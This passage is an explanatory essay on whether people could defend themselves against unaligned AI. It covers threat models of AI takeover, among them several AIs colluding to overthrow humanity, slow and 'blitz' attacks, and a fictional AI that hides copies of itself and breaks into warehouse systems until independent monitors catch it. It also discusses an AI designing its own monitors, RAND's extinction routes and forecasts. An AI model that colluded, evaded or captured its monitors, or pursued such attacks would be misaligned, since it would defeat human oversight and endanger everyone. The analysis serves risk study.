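Finnveden expects that if several superintelligences exist and all are unaligned, they will overthrow humanity together and divide what they gain. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people and inform on the others. People can make promises through courts and other institutions they want to preserve, while an AI planning a coup has shown that it breaks rules. Another commenter thought an AI might prefer a deal with humans for 80% of the future to a deal with two other AIs for a third of it.

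Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer so much, though a smaller offer might satisfy an AI with modest wants. Another reply was that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or trust any tool it gave them to verify one. If such deals worked, the defensive burden would include whatever people gave their AI ally in return.

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) makes two main changes to the original scenario. OpenBrain faces closer competition, with two American rivals only a month behind, and events unfold differently after it learns that its best model is unaligned. Veld keeps the original dates because changing too many assumptions at once would make the comparison hard to interpret.

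According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, people keep Earth in the end and the AIs take the stars. Someone who mainly wants the people alive today to survive could call that a success, but by Christiano's measure it is a heavy defeat because nearly all the universe's resources are beyond Earth.

### A slow takeover and a sudden one

The takeover in *AI 2027* is slow, and the unaligned AI gains control of the economy long before it attacks. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, July 2025) describes a sudden takeover, or "blitz". An AI that is superhuman only at some things, such as hacking, might attack power, banking and communications, sabotage industrial machinery and blackmail people on a large scale. It would aim to cause enough chaos that it could survive and gather resources.

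Some people argue that an unaligned AI would wait until it was sure to win. Barten and Martin reply that it might act sooner, even if it didn't fear being shut down, because it might overestimate its own strength or want something short of world control.

Slow attacks and blitzes require different preparations. A slow attack gives people years to install defenses, but the attacker may control the companies that make them. In a blitz, people still own nearly everything, but they have only the defenses already working that day.

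The essay also gives speculative estimates of the balance in six domains. (The authors used AI to help write parts of it.)

| Domain | Advantage today | What could help attackers | What could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly with attackers | Rapid design of new pathogens | Rapid detection, locally made treatments, vaccines that spread between people |
| Computer security | Moderately with attackers | Automated discovery and use of flaws | Provably correct software, automatic repairs |
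| Information for the public | Unclear, perhaps with attackers | Mass-produced propaganda | Tools that check claims |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to a person's weaknesses | Personal AI advisers |
| Physical security | Depends on the situation | New weapons and better drones | Surveillance, lasers, stronger infrastructure |
| Control of industries | Uncertain | Profits from legal and illegal business | Aligned AI that occupies those industries first |

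Defenders don't have a clear advantage in any of the six. The best technical answer may also be hard to use. For example, vaccines that spread between people could protect a population without anyone having to deliver billions of doses, but they would also reach people who hadn't agreed to them, and it is unclear whether they would be legal or acceptable.

Barten and Martin tell a hopeful story about LogiCore-7, a fictional AI whose designers fail to notice that it is unaligned. It hides copies of itself and breaks into warehouse control systems. Separate security monitors detect the unusual traffic and computing use, and operators isolate it before it does serious harm. The story ends differently from *AI 2027* largely because LogiCore-7 has no influence over its monitors, whereas the unaligned AI in *AI 2027* designed much of the system that was supposed to monitor it. The operators stop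 LogiCore-7 before it attacks anyone, so the story doesn't test how well people could survive an attack.

### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. Vermeer describes their results in Scientific American.

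They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

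The third threat was the release of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make all of Earth too hot to live on. Respirators and vaccines would not protect against this. But an attacker would need to build a large chemical industry and hide it from international monitoring, so inspecting factories would probably be a much cheaper defense than cooling everyone's shelter.

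Vermeer says an AI would need four things to kill everyone: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without human support. A defender could stop it by denying it any one of these. Robots would make this harder, because they could replace the human helpers and the people who maintain the AI's machines.

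The Existential Risk Observatory replies that these obstacles mostly disappear after people lose control. A ruling AI could order some people to kill others or trick a small group into making weapons, and past genocides needed little technology. Both arguments are reasons to think that preventing a takeover is easier than protecting people afterward. RAND's standard may also be much stricter than what an attacker needs, since Greenblatt thinks killing 90% of people or fewer could be enough to take over.

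### Three stages

These sources describe, sometimes only in passing, how the burden of protecting people could change over three periods. The first is today, the second is a transition in which attacks mature before people have built the defenses, and the third is when the technology is mature and attackers and defenders have discovered most of what there is to find.

| Source | Today | Transition | Mature technology |
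|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Useful defenses are under development | Defense is unrealistic if one AI gets far ahead, but possible if others keep up | Software strongly favors defenders, but biological war is still very dangerous without uploading |
| Kokotajlo | People have more room to prepare if AI advances slowly | A six-month lead is probably too large to overcome | An aligned superintelligence could counter any particular attack, if there is one |
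| *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* | Attackers lead in biology and computer security | A blitz could exploit existing weaknesses | Uncertain |

Nobody cited in the table thinks people are well protected now, and the transition looks like the most dangerous stage. Greenblatt also expects the defense ratio to be highest during an intermediate period. Vermeer doesn't divide his study by time, but the kind of extinction he studies becomes possible only when machines can maintain themselves, because an AI that needs human maintenance can't outlive everyone.

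The burden of protecting vulnerable humans may be bounded at some stages of AI development but not at others. Today it is small because few attackers are capable, even though most people are exposed. During the transition to mature technology, it could exceed any defender's resources before falling to a manageable level. A defender that would have won with mature technology could therefore lose everything before reaching it.

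### Knowing how to defend people and doing it

Buterin's strongest claims are about what defenders could build. In a general comment written before he read the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, questioned whether defenders actually build such things. If defensive AI reliably came first, he asked, why had nobody already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots? He added that even COVID-19 hadn't led to massive investment in defenses against the next disaster. These examples show that people can have a warning and the ability to respond and still do little, though they don't show that defense is impossible.

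AI may widen this gap because it speeds up research more than installation. Suppose an attack takes 24 months to develop, while a defense takes 12 months to design and 36 to install. If both sides start together, people are exposed from month 24 to month 48. If AI makes research ten times as fast and installation twice as fast, the attack is ready after 2.4 months and the defense after 19.2.

In the faster world, people are exposed for about 17 months instead of 24, but the danger begins almost two years sooner. In those 17 months, the attacker could develop seven more attacks one after another, compared with only one in the slower world. The defender could avoid the exposure entirely by starting 17 months before the attacker, but only with general measures such as filters and stored food.

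War games suggest that officials think first of warning systems. RAND's 2026 report on its "Viral Uplift" exercises, part of a series about the arrival of advanced AI, highlights proposals to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities, improve biological surveillance and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. All of these would help people learn about an attack sooner, but they would save many more lives if those people already had masks.

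### How short the transition might be

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

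Forecasts like these can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people acted to slow progress.

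Some forecasters expect attackers to gain an enormous advantage. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, expects AIs produced by a rapid cycle of self-improvement to develop new weapons very quickly and defeat humanity very easily. Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption and now sits on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine describes the belief that a coup could happen that soon as an outlier view, even among people who worry about such risks.

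Whether the date is 2027 or 2028 matters little for defenses that take years to install. At the average pace in health care, hospitals would not patch a software flaw disclosed on November 10, 2026 until March 2028. A vaccination campaign as fast as the one against COVID-19, starting from a genome published the same day, would give half the world's people a first dose by about the end of August 2028. AI might shorten both times, but it would have to change factories, clinics and public behavior as well as research.

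The arrival of automated researchers wouldn't necessarily lead to an immediate attack. In *AI 2027*, two and a half years pass between superintelligence and the attack, while the AI builds robots and gains people's trust. An aligned side that kept control of its own factories could use such a delay to build defenses, but a blitz would leave it no time to do so.

People could also lengthen the transition on purpose. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China, along with much more openness from AI companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in 30.

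The extra time would help more with installation than with cost. Respirators, cleaner public buildings, a year's supply of grain and early detection would cost roughly 3% to 10% of one year's world output, or 0.2% to 0.8% a year if spread over the 13 years from 2027 to 2040. A delay would give farmers and factories time to produce what people needed, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone bought the equipment.
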